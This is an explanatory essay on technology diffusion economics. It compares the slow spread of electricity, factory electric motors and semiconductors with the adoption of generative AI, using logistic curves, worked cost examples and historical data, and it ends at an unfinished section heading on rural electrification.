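# Why electricity and semiconductors spread slowly, and whether AI is being adopted at unprecedented speed

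## What it means for a technology to spread, and how speed is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its potential users over time, and it has usually taken decades. Electric power went on sale in New York in 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that about 30 percent of American households still had no connection in 1929. Semiconductors, the materials used to make transistors and computer chips, also spread slowly. Researchers built the first transistor in 1947, but some American industries made no substantial use of computers and software until after 1985. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, appears to be spreading faster. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, report survey results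 showing that 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI three years later.

The common claim that AI is being adopted at unprecedented speed is hard to judge without knowing what each adoption figure counts. A household with a single electric lamp, a factory full of motors and a person who used a chatbot once can all be counted as adopters.

Thomas Edison invented his incandescent lamp in 1879 and opened the first large central power station, at Pearl Street in New York, in 1882. Electricity probably first drove machinery in a factory in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant started up in 1894, and together with alternating current it made electricity cheaper to produce and to send over long distances. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing.

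In 1947 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor, a small semiconductor switch that could replace the vacuum tube. In 1971 Intel produced the 4004, a microprocessor, which put the core of a computer on one chip. Affordable personal computers followed in the 1980s. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau saw no sign that the spread of computers among firms or households was slowing.

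Data on AI adoption cover only a short period. The survey by Bick and colleagues began in August 2024, when 45 percent of working-age adults used generative AI, and the share reached 62 percent in May 2026. Every comparison of adoption speed also depends on the chosen start date, and counting from ChatGPT leaves out the earlier decades of research.

### Adoption rates and the logistic curve

An adoption rate is the share of a stated group (people, households, firms or countries) that uses a technology at a given date. Saturation is the level at which the rate stops rising, and it may be well below 100 percent. Electric motors levelled off at around 90 percent of the horsepower in American factories. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) suggests that this was presumably because other kinds of motor suited some specialised uses better.

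Adoption rates plotted against time usually trace an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. Economists commonly describe the S with the logistic curve:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^-(a+bt))

L(t) is the adoption rate at time t, e is the constant, about 2.718, and K is the ceiling where adoption levels off. A larger b means faster adoption and a steeper S-curve. Changing a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. Adoption reaches half the ceiling when t equals -a/b, and the curve is symmetrical around that point.

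The electric motor's share of factory horsepower can serve as an example. It was about 4 percent in 1898, according to Hall, and 78 percent in 1929, according to Devine. With a ceiling K of 90 percent and t counted in years from 1898, the equation can be rearranged as ln(L/(K-L)) = a + bt and solved for a and b. In 1898 t is zero, so a = ln(4/86) = -3.07. In 1929 t is 31 and the left side is ln(78/12) = 1.87, so b = (1.87 + 3.07)/31 = 0.159. The resulting curve passes through 17 percent in 1908, 48 percent in 1918 and 76 percent in 1928. It reaches half its ceiling in 1917. The climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths always takes 4.39/b years, which is about 28 years here.

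Two observations are little evidence for a curve, but this one agrees with the history between them. It bends upward most sharply in 1909, and Hall places the take-off at about 1910. It passes 50 percent shortly before 1920, and Devine reports that electricity had replaced steam as the main source of motive power by 1920.

Such curves are hard to fit to a young technology because nobody knows K yet. The AI survey recorded a rise from 44.6 to 61.8 percent over 21 months. If every working-age adult will eventually use generative AI, b is 0.40 a year and the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths takes 11 years. If use will stop at 70 percent, the same two observations give a b of 0.83 and a climb of just over five years. Changing the assumed ceiling from 100 to 70 percent therefore roughly doubles the estimated speed. Both curves predict 63 or 64 percent for August 2026. The survey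 found 60.8 percent, which may reflect a lower ceiling or ordinary sampling noise.

### Why the start is slow

The most common explanation, according to the survey article *Models of Technology Diffusion*, is the epidemic model, in which people are held back by not knowing about a technology, what it does, or how to use it, and learn these things from existing users. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slows again near the end because few non-users remain. If every meeting between a user and a non-user has the same chance of passing on the knowledge, the yearly gain in adoption is b × L × (1 - L/K), which produces exactly the logistic curve. For the motor figures above, the gain peaks in 1917 at 3.6 percentage points a year.

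In the main rival, the probit model, adoption can be gradual even if everyone knows about the technology, because possible users differ in what they would gain from it or what it would cost them. Each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. Hall gives the example of the mechanical reaper, taken from the economic historian Paul David. A reaper was a fixed cost, so it paid only on farms above a certain size, and Britain's small hedged fields delayed its adoption there. If the price of reapers falls a little each year, the size of farm at which one pays falls too. Few farms are very large or very small and many are in between, so a steady fall in price makes use rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-curve. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits a 1969 paper by David, unpublished for many years, with deriving S-curves from such differences among adopters.

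Both models produce an S-curve, so adoption data that fit an S-curve are not evidence for one model over the other. The models differ on what would shorten the slow start. Publicity helps if people lack information, but only a cheaper or better version will help if the technology costs too much or does too little for most of them. The two obstacles often occur together, and Hall notes that combining the models reinforces the S shape.

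Costs and benefits also change while a technology spreads. Early versions often improve only slightly on what people already have, and makers learn from their first customers how to do better. Stokey (2021) argues in *Technology Diffusion* that adoption by a few makes adoption by many easier, because the cost of adopting a technology falls as it improves. The old technology may improve as well. Sailing ships became much more productive during the nineteenth century as they competed with steam, and this slowed their replacement.

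Buyers may also have reason to wait even when adopting now would be profitable. Hall describes the decision at any moment as a choice between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits arrive year by year, but the buyer spends most of the money and learning time at the outset and cannot recover either. A buyer who waits may avoid a mistake or get a better product for less. A steep fall in price makes buying more attractive, but it also gives buyers a reason to wait if they expect it to continue. Jovanovic and Rousseau offer waiting as one possible reason why information technology spread more slowly than electricity had, even though it improved far faster. Relative to other consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while that of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 in the four decades after 1960.

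### Breadth, depth and usage lags

An adoption rate normally measures only whether a person or company uses a technology, so a company in which one worker uses it counts the same as a company in which everybody does (Comin and Mestieri, 2013, *Technology Diffusion*). Economists distinguish breadth of use (the extensive margin), which is how many possible users have adopted a technology, from depth of use (the intensive margin), which is how much each adopter uses it.

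Comin and Mestieri illustrate the difference with payment cards. The number of card transactions per head is the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of transactions per cardholder. If 60 percent of people in one country hold cards and each cardholder makes 10 transactions a year, the country averages 6 per head. If 30 percent hold cards in a second country and each makes 40 transactions, it averages 12 per head, twice as many even though half the share of people hold cards. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* applies the same reasoning to electricity: a household that has only electric light gains much less than one that also runs a refrigerator and other appliances.

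For generative AI, breadth and depth of use are far apart. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the survey by Bick and colleagues, shows that 60.8 percent of working-age Americans used the technology in August 2026 and 40.5 percent of employed people used it for work, but the hours in which workers used it made up 5.3 percent of all working hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), by the same researchers, finds a similar gap between occupations and tasks. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in fewer than 3 percent of job tasks do most of the people who perform the task use AI for it. Depth can also grow while breadth barely changes. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026), which draws on separate polling, reports that the share of American adults who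 used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 to 19 percent between March and August 2026. Over roughly the same months, the share of working-age adults using it at all rose by only about three points.

Comparing the share of adults who use AI with electric motors' share of horsepower means comparing breadth with something much closer to depth. The 78 percent that motors reached in 1929 is a share of horsepower, so a mill that ran one small motor beside a large steam engine barely affected it. The nearest counterpart for AI is probably the 5.3 percent of working hours, while the 60.8 percent of adults is better compared with the share of households with an electrical connection.

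The logistic curve fits less well when adoption is measured by how much people use a technology, not just how many people use it. Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs, with use measured in quantities such as electricity produced or cars per head. The curve fitted poorly in 53 percent of them, most often because the ceiling on use kept rising. Although a person can adopt electricity only once, there is no obvious limit to how much they will eventually use.

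Quantities are also hard to compare across technologies, because kilowatt-hours and computers have no common unit. Diego Comin and other colleagues got round this by converting the gaps between countries into years. For a given country and year, their "usage lag" is the number of years since the United States last used the technology as intensively. Uruguay produced as much electricity per head in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

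A usage lag measures how many years a country's use of a technology trails that of the United States, not how long the technology took to arrive. Uruguay had electricity long before 1990, but it used much less per head than the United States did. Because the measure compares other countries with the United States, it cannot show how fast the United States itself moved. A short lag may also hide a large gap in quantity if American use was rising steeply. Comin and Mestieri therefore separate how late a technology arrives from how much of it people use in the long run. On a logarithmic scale, their plots of electricity production in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya look like copies of one curve, shifted sideways where the technology came late and downward where long-run use is lower. Across 25 technologies, the average country's long-run use is about 54 percent of the Western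 level.

### General-purpose technologies and the spending they require

Electricity and semiconductors are both standard examples of a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the concept in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992) to describe a technology that most sectors can use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those sectors more worthwhile. Such a technology performs a generic function. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, which could be used for sewing, polishing and cutting as well as for pumping and milling. Chips provide binary logic, the processing of ones and zeros, which few people would have guessed could control the mixture of fuel and air in a car engine. Jovanovic and Rousseau observe that most technologies have each of these three properties to some degree, so the category has no sharp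 boundary.

The third property helps explain slow diffusion. Users of a general-purpose technology must do some inventing of their own, known as co-invention, to fit it to their products and work. Better motors make redesigning a factory more rewarding, and redesigned factories enlarge the market for better motors. But neither the technology's maker nor its user collects the whole gain from its own effort, and neither can easily foresee what the other will do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both will innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary market purchases.

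Co-invention usually goes together with complementary investment, the spending on buildings, equipment, training and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Hall cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that puts the full cost of adopting a networked computer system at about ten times the cost of the hardware. Complementary investment slows adoption by raising its cost. It also takes time, which delays productivity gains at firms that have already adopted the technology. Hall's historical parallel is the electrified factory. To use electric power well, a manufacturer had to redesign the plant's layout and reassign its tasks, so the change tended to come slowly, or when a firm was building a new plant anyway.

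## Why factories took decades to switch to electric motors

Until the late nineteenth century, an American factory usually ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. In a multi-storey building, the engine stood in the basement or on the first floor and turned a vertical main shaft, as Weber (2003) describes in *Line Shafts and Belts*. On each floor, a horizontal line shaft about three inches thick hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the room. Belts connected the line shaft to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

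The whole system turned from morning until night, however many machines were in use. Turning the shafting alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, according to contemporary estimates collected by Devine. When the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts to oil and tighten, and fire could spread between floors through the holes made for the belts.

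Electric motors could solve all of these problems, but the early ones solved few because owners installed them at the end of the old shafts.

### From one engine to one motor per machine

In electric line shaft drive, the earliest arrangement, a motor replaced the engine that turned a factory's shafts. Devine found that this did not change how power reached the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill gained cheap power, carried by overhead wire from a dam upriver. Small workshops also benefited, because small steam engines burned far more fuel for their output than large ones. But in 1891 a large factory with a good supply of coal could still drive its machines more cheaply by steam. A shoe factory in Maine was still using electric line shaft drive in 1962.

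Group drive came into use in the 1890s. Engineers divided a factory's machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. A shop with no work could now switch off its motor, and a factory that changed over from steam typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

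Group drive had other advantages that were harder to price. A breakdown stopped one group of machines instead of the whole factory. Insurers often charged less for fire cover, because fire could no longer spread through the holes cut for belts. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a plant in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached.

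Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated shafting. It usually cost more to install than group drive. A motor serving a group needed only enough power for the group's average load plus a margin, but a motor serving one machine had to meet that machine's peak, so the motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the combined capacity. Owners saved on energy, belts and maintenance, and could build lighter roofs. But the total cost of driving machinery was less than a tenth of the cost of production, so even a large saving there made little difference.

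Unit drive was worth having because it increased output. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and found that production often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the average factory may have gained less, but the reasons they gave are plausible. Machines could stand in the order the work passed through them, overhead cranes could travel where the shafts had been, and tools ran at a steady speed because there were no belts to slip.

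The biggest change was in the building. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. The walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy overhead shafting, and workers no longer carried half-finished goods back to a machine they had already passed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites a 1934 estimate that handling materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill.

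So swapping the engine for a motor, the cheapest step, gained an owner very little, while the largest gains required a different factory and different machines. Toolmakers had always built for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive. Group drive remained common through the First World War, and a General Electric engineer recommended it for many uses as late as 1926. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

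### Why owners kept their old plant

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, just over 50 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. The historian Paul David made this slow change a standard case for economists with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which used it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. His main explanation, which he repeated in work with Gavin Wright, is that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable.

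An old plant can be worse than a new one and still be cheaper to keep, because its owner has already paid for it. The invented figures below illustrate this. All three plants make the same quantity of goods. The old plant has no resale value, a new plant lasts 30 years, and the owner can borrow at 6 percent, which means repaying about $7,260 a year on every $100,000 borrowed.

| Invented figures | Existing steam plant | New steam plant | New electric plant |
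|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Already paid | $140,000 | $150,000 |
| Repayments per year | $0 | $10,200 | $10,900 |
| Running cost per year | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Full cost per year | $100,000 | $110,200 | $100,900 |

The electric plant costs 10 percent less to run. Someone building a new factory would save $9,300 a year by choosing it over a new steam plant, but the owner of the existing steam plant would lose $900 a year by switching. Both electricity and steam can therefore be sensible choices, and electricity spreads only as fast as old plants wear out and new ones open.

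This matches the experience of electricity companies, which had more success selling power for machinery to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own. Devine reports that few manufacturers were willing to write off installed equipment early. Many instead added motors to the shafts and machines they had. In David and Wright's view, this mix of old and new equipment often limited how much a factory gained from electricity.

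The steam owner's margin in the example is thin, and several kinds of change would remove it:

- If the interest rate falls from 6 to 5 percent, the electric plant's full cost drops to about $99,800.
- If $3,000 of the electric plant's running cost is for power and the price of power halves, its full cost drops to $99,400.
- Suppose wages make up $50,000 of the running cost of the steam plant and $42,000 of that of the electric one. If wages rise by half, the steam plant costs $125,000 a year and the electric plant $121,900. The electric plant stays cheaper even if building costs go up by a quarter.

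American manufacturers saw large changes in both power prices and wages between 1914 and the early 1920s.

### Cheaper power from central stations

A manufacturer who wanted electric motors in 1900 usually had to buy a generator as well. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in American manufacturing still ran on electricity generated on site. By 1919, 57 percent ran on electricity bought from utilities. The utilities' generating capacity overtook that of all other industrial establishments combined after about 1914, and their rates fell substantially relative to other prices between 1914 and 1917.

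Power was such a small part of total cost that a lower electricity rate alone would have persuaded only owners who were already close to switching. But buying electricity also spared a manufacturer the cost of a power plant. This mattered most to small firms, many of which had rented space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shared shaft. Some utilities also reduced the cost of switching. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

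David and Wright hold that electrification gained real momentum only after this fall in rates, but the census figures don't clearly show this. The motor's share of capacity rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by about 25 points between 1919 and 1929, so it was already rising quickly in the first decade, when factories' own generators still supplied most of the power. Cheaper central power probably affected which factories could electrify, and how thoroughly, more than it affected the overall pace of electrification.

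### The productivity surge of the 1920s

If redesigned factories were as good as their builders said, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital, should have grown faster. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The total gain over those ten years was 76 percent in manufacturing, compared with 22 percent in the whole private economy.

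The gain was also widespread. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception was transportation equipment, which includes cars, and only because its productivity had grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Separate inventions in separate industries should have produced a more uneven pattern. Acceleration in nearly every group points to a shared cause, and electricity is an obvious candidate.

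To connect the two, David and Wright look at how much capital industries used per unit of output. A factory with no heavy shafting, a lighter building and fewer stoppages should produce more per dollar invested. Between 1899 and 1909 the ratio of capital to output rose in all 17 of the industry groups they examine, and between 1909 and 1919 it rose in 12. In the 1920s it fell in all but two. Industries that had electrified more of their power tended to show larger gains in output per unit of capital, and this correlation grew stronger over the decade.

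They also find that industries with large gains in output per unit of capital tended to have large gains in output per worker. If firms had simply been replacing workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. A better layout would be expected to raise both. All of this evidence is correlational, though. Industries that put up many new buildings in the 1920s would have acquired motors, modern machines and modern management together, and it is hard to separate their effects by comparing industries.

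Electric motors spread slightly more in 1909–19 than in 1919–29, but productivity grew only 0.2 percent a year in the earlier decade and 5.3 percent a year in the later one. Electrification can explain this difference only if factories changed how they used motors in the 1920s, moving from group drive in old buildings to unit drive in new ones.

Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed their power, so the evidence for such a change is indirect. The best of it is probably Devine's series for power capacity relative to capital. The ratio stayed roughly level from 1889 to 1919 and then rose by 36 percent in ten years. A rise of that kind is just what unit drive would produce, since it needs several times as much motor capacity to do the same work. (For the same reason, the motor's share of horsepower somewhat exaggerates its share of the work by 1929.)

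Even on favourable estimates, electricity accounts for only part of the surge. Damron notes that growth accounting studies, which divide growth among its sources, attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929 to electrification. If total growth was 5.3 percent a year, electrification contributed 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The remainder, at least 2.6 points a year, would still have been far above anything in the previous three decades.

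### Wages, investment and the experience of other countries

Some of the remainder may have come from the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this supply of workers, and Congress then blocked it by law in the early 1920s. The hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

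Higher wages gave manufacturers a reason to redesign their factories, as in the example above, but would also have pushed them to save labour in ways unrelated to electricity. David and Wright treat the rise in wages as a largely independent cause and argue that the 1920s were extraordinary because it coincided with electrification. It also helped that firms were building many new factories, so many could install unit drive without scrapping existing equipment.

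Britain offers a partial test, because its wages rose similarly but its access to cheap power was more limited. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. But Britain's electricity supply was fragmented, and it built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, and was faster after 1929 than before.

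Higher wages were evidently not enough to produce a surge as large as America's, and electricity seems not to have been enough either. By the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but their productivity had never grown at anything like 5 percent a year. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of coping with high wages, and that American high schools were producing workers who could learn new routines quickly, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing was replacing them. Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets, which confounds the comparison. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, put more weight on electricity itself and argue that the United States accelerated earlier because electric technology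 spread much faster there than in the other countries they examined.

Japan fits David's explanation of the delay fairly well. Steam engines had high fixed costs, and many of Japan's small weaving workshops had never bought one. When small electric motors became available, these workshops could go straight from hand looms to power looms, with no engine to write off. By 1930 the switch to electric power was more complete in Japanese factories than in American ones, though Japan also had the advantage of starting with borrowed technology and could skip some of the early mistakes.

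Productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2 percent a year in 1908–20, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent in the 1930s, a much smoother path than the American one. David and Wright infer that the First World War may have delayed investment in American factories, so that part of the American surge in the 1920s was catching up. From 1909 to 1937, American productivity growth averaged 2.5 percent a year, slightly less than Japan's 2.9 percent over nearly the same years.

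### Places where the gains came early

David relies mostly on national figures for whole industries, but more recent work with local data finds that some factories benefited from electricity long before the 1920s. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census figures for industries in large urban US counties from 1890 to 1940. Before long-distance transmission became practical, cheap electricity was available mainly near hydroelectric plants, and it was worth most to industries that used a lot of power.

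They therefore compare industries that used a lot of power before electrification with those that used little, and ask whether the gap between them widened more in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. It did, and by 1900 productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster near hydropower. By 1920, in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, productivity had grown about 10 percent more in an industry with high power use (the 75th percentile) than in one with low use (the 25th), beyond any such gap elsewhere. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries were also using more capital and a different mix of workers, so reorganisation did not have to take decades.

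When Fiszbein and colleagues leave out location and compare industries nationwide, they find the same long delay as earlier researchers. They argue that early electricity was not worth having for most factories because cheap power was not available nearby. If learning to reorganise a factory had been the main obstacle, factories near hydropower should have struggled with it too.

The results are harder to reconcile with the claim that existing factories and equipment were the main obstacle, but they do not refute it. Counties near waterfalls also had old steam engines, but their productivity still rose. However, county figures cannot show whether established factories converted to electricity or new electric ones opened nearby, and only conversion would count against David's argument. Fiszbein and colleagues also measure value added per worker, which rises when firms buy more machinery even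 if total factor productivity does not, so the early gains they find are not quite the same as the surge of the 1920s.

Most of the American census returns from these years no longer exist, but Damron found detailed reports on factories in North Carolina and used them to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 percent. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, to avoid mistaking the advantages of better-run mills for the effects of electricity.

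The extra machinery and energy in these mills explain little of the rise in output per worker, which fits engineers' accounts of the gains from a better layout. Electrified mills did not run more night shifts or move to higher-quality products, two other supposed benefits.

Damron also found that factories with water power were less likely to switch to electricity than those with steam, which supports David's point about equipment that owners had already paid for. A dam and a water wheel are expensive to build but need no coal, so their running costs are low and replacing them with electric power saves less.

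The other two patterns in the North Carolina records have less to do with old equipment. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, probably because corporations could raise money more easily. The example assumes the owner could borrow $150,000 at 6 percent, but many real owners could not. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Farther away, a mill that wanted cheap hydropower had to wait for someone to build power lines.

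## Why electricity grids reached homes and farms slowly

Before a home could use electricity from the grid, someone had to build a power station and run local distribution lines along the street. Unless the station was close by, the town also needed high-voltage transmission lines to bring in the electricity. The house needed wiring, and the people in it needed a lamp or an appliance worth paying for. A factory could skip most of these steps by running its own generator, but generators cost too much for most families. Fewer than 4 percent of American farms owned one in 1930, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017).

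### Getting electricity beyond the neighbourhood

A month after opening, Edison's Pearl Street station had 59 customers with a total of about 400 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Its six generators could have lit about 7,200 lamps, but its nearly 100,000 feet of copper wire served only about one square mile of New York's financial district.

The area was so small because the station supplied low-voltage direct current, which flows in one direction. The power a wire carries is its voltage times its current, while the power it loses as heat is its resistance times the square of the current. Suppose customers need 10 kilowatts at 100 volts. The current is 100 amperes, and a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms loses 1,000 watts, a tenth of what it delivers. At 2,000 volts the current is only 5 amperes, and the same wire loses 2.5 watts. Resistance is proportional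 to length, so at 2,000 volts a wire of the same thickness could be 400 times as long before it lost 1,000 watts.

Nobody could safely run household lamps at 2,000 volts, though, and engineers in the 1880s had no cheap way to lower the voltage of direct current at the end of a line. They could cheaply lower the voltage of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, by using a transformer. A transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core, and it raises or lowers the voltage while wasting little power. A utility could therefore transmit power at high voltage and lower the voltage near the customer. The Niagara Falls plant used alternating current to supply Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

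High-voltage equipment took decades to develop. Lewis and Severnini note that the highest transmission voltages rose from below 50,000 volts in 1900 to above 150,000 in the 1920s. Before then, utilities usually built their stations near cities and rarely connected one city's system to another's. Longer lines let them build where fuel and water were cheap, which mattered more as stations grew. A 30-megawatt coal-fired station burned over 500 tons of coal a day and needed 200,000 tons of cooling water.

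Larger stations were also more efficient. American utilities used 78 percent less fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1932 than in 1902. The average household price fell from almost 17 cents a kilowatt-hour at the start of the century to 5.6 cents in 1932.

### Load factor and the search for daytime customers

A utility that cannot store electricity cheaply has to build enough capacity for its busiest hour, and it pays for that capacity all year. Load factor is average use divided by capacity. A year has 8,760 hours, so one kilowatt of capacity delivers 8,760 kilowatt-hours multiplied by the load factor. If F is the yearly fixed cost of a kilowatt of capacity, then:

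fixed cost per kilowatt-hour = F / (8,760 × load factor)

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $35. At a load factor of 20 percent, each kilowatt delivers 1,752 kilowatt-hours a year, so the fixed cost is 2.0 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 50 percent, it delivers 4,380 kilowatt-hours, and the fixed cost falls to 0.8 cents. The higher load factor cuts the utility's fixed cost per kilowatt-hour by 60 percent, even though its equipment costs the same.

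Early utilities had poor load factors because they mostly sold light. Lighting brought in 83 percent of the operating earnings of 3,620 American power stations in about 1902, according to figures reprinted in Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*. A station that ran at full output for just under five hours each evening and stood idle the rest of the day would have had a load factor of 20 percent.

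Streetcars and factory motors used power during the day, when the lamps were off. If a factory needs 100 kilowatts from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and a group of homes needs 100 kilowatts from 5 p.m. to 10 p.m., separate stations would need 200 kilowatts of capacity in total and would have load factors of 38 and 21 percent. A single 100-kilowatt station could serve both, with a load factor of 58 percent.

This gave utilities a reason to charge daytime customers very little. Any price above fuel and other running costs helped pay for equipment that would otherwise have stood idle. Large customers were also cheaper to connect and bill. In 1937 large commercial users paid an average of 1.14 cents a kilowatt-hour, while non-farm households paid 4.32 cents.

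Homes could also help a utility that already served factories, because household demand in the mornings and evenings fitted around industry's peaks. Utilities realised this only gradually. *Electrification, Household* describes how they held back from supplying electricity for housework until about 1920, partly because the power stations and lines would have cost so much. Many also sold gas for cooking and heating, and electric stoves threatened that business.

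### Wiring and appliances

A house needed wiring before it could use electricity from a line in the street, and early wiring mostly supplied lights. The Oregon History Project notes that builders usually ran it to fixed lamps in the walls or ceiling. An owner who later bought an electric iron might have had no socket for it, or one that did not fit its plug. Six of the largest manufacturers did not agree to standardise their plugs and outlets until 1917.

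Households had few electrical appliances to plug in at first. Jovanovic and Rousseau argue that the benefits of electricity outweighed its costs for most households only after 1915, when small motors spread and affordable appliances began to appear. By the end of the 1920s, nearly 70 percent of American households had an electrical connection, 60 percent owned an electric iron, 28 percent a vacuum cleaner and 20 percent a washing machine.

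These delays reinforced one another. Appliance makers had a small market while few homes had power, and families had little reason to pay for wiring while electricity offered only better lighting.

### The pause after 1929

American households connected quickly once appliances were available, but growth stopped after 1929. The share of homes with electricity rose from 8 percent in 1907 to nearly 70 percent in 1929, and was 67 percent in 1932.

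| Year | All US households with electricity | US farms with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 8% | No figure |
| 1929–30 | Nearly 70% | About 10% |
| 1932 | 67% | 11% |
| 1940 | 79% | 33% |
| 1955–60 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Not all the sources measure the same thing. The 79 percent figure for 1940 is the share of occupied homes with electric lighting. *America 250* (2026), by the Washington news station WTOP, dates near-complete coverage of homes to 1955, while Lewis and Severnini date near-complete electrification of farms to 1960.

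The Depression probably explains the timing of the pause, since few families were buying or building houses. But the national average also combined non-farm households, which were approaching saturation, with farms. In 1930 about 85 percent of non-farm households had electricity, compared with fewer than 10 percent of farms. If farms made up about a fifth of households, those rates average out at 70 percent. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to the national figures in 1932 could easily have mistaken 70 percent for the ceiling.

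Connected homes kept increasing their electricity use during the pause. Historical figures from the U.S. Census Bureau show that residential use rose by 22 percent between 1929 and 1932, while industrial use fell by 23 percent. By 1940 residential use was about two and a half times its 1929 level. The share of homes with electricity had risen by only about ten percentage points, so most of the growth came from each connected home using more.

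### Why farms waited

A mile of distribution line costs roughly the same whether it passes three houses or a hundred. An industry magazine quoted by Lewis and Severnini estimated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in the country.

Before 1935, a mile of rural line cost about $2,000. The table below divides this cost among different numbers of customers, assuming that the utility borrows the money at 6 percent and repays it over 25 years. City and rural lines differed much less in cost per mile than in customers per mile.

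| Customers per mile | Line cost per customer | Repayments per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $1.60 |
| 50 | $40 | $3.10 |
| 10 | $200 | $15.60 |
| 3 | $667 | $52.20 |

In the early 1930s, the average connected home used roughly 600 kilowatt-hours a year. At that level of use, the line alone would cost a farm family 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the 5.6 cents the average household paid in total for electricity. A city family's share of the line would cost about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

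Utilities tested rural service in the 1920s and mostly decided against it. Their trade body, the National Electric Light Association, supervised the building of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. A trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928 was more encouraging. Its eight farms used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. About 70 percent of it was used in the household and for pumping water, and the rest ran farm machines. But the organisers had lent or given the farms appliances and equipment for free, so the trial could not show how much electricity ordinary farmers would have bought.

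### The Rural Electrification Administration

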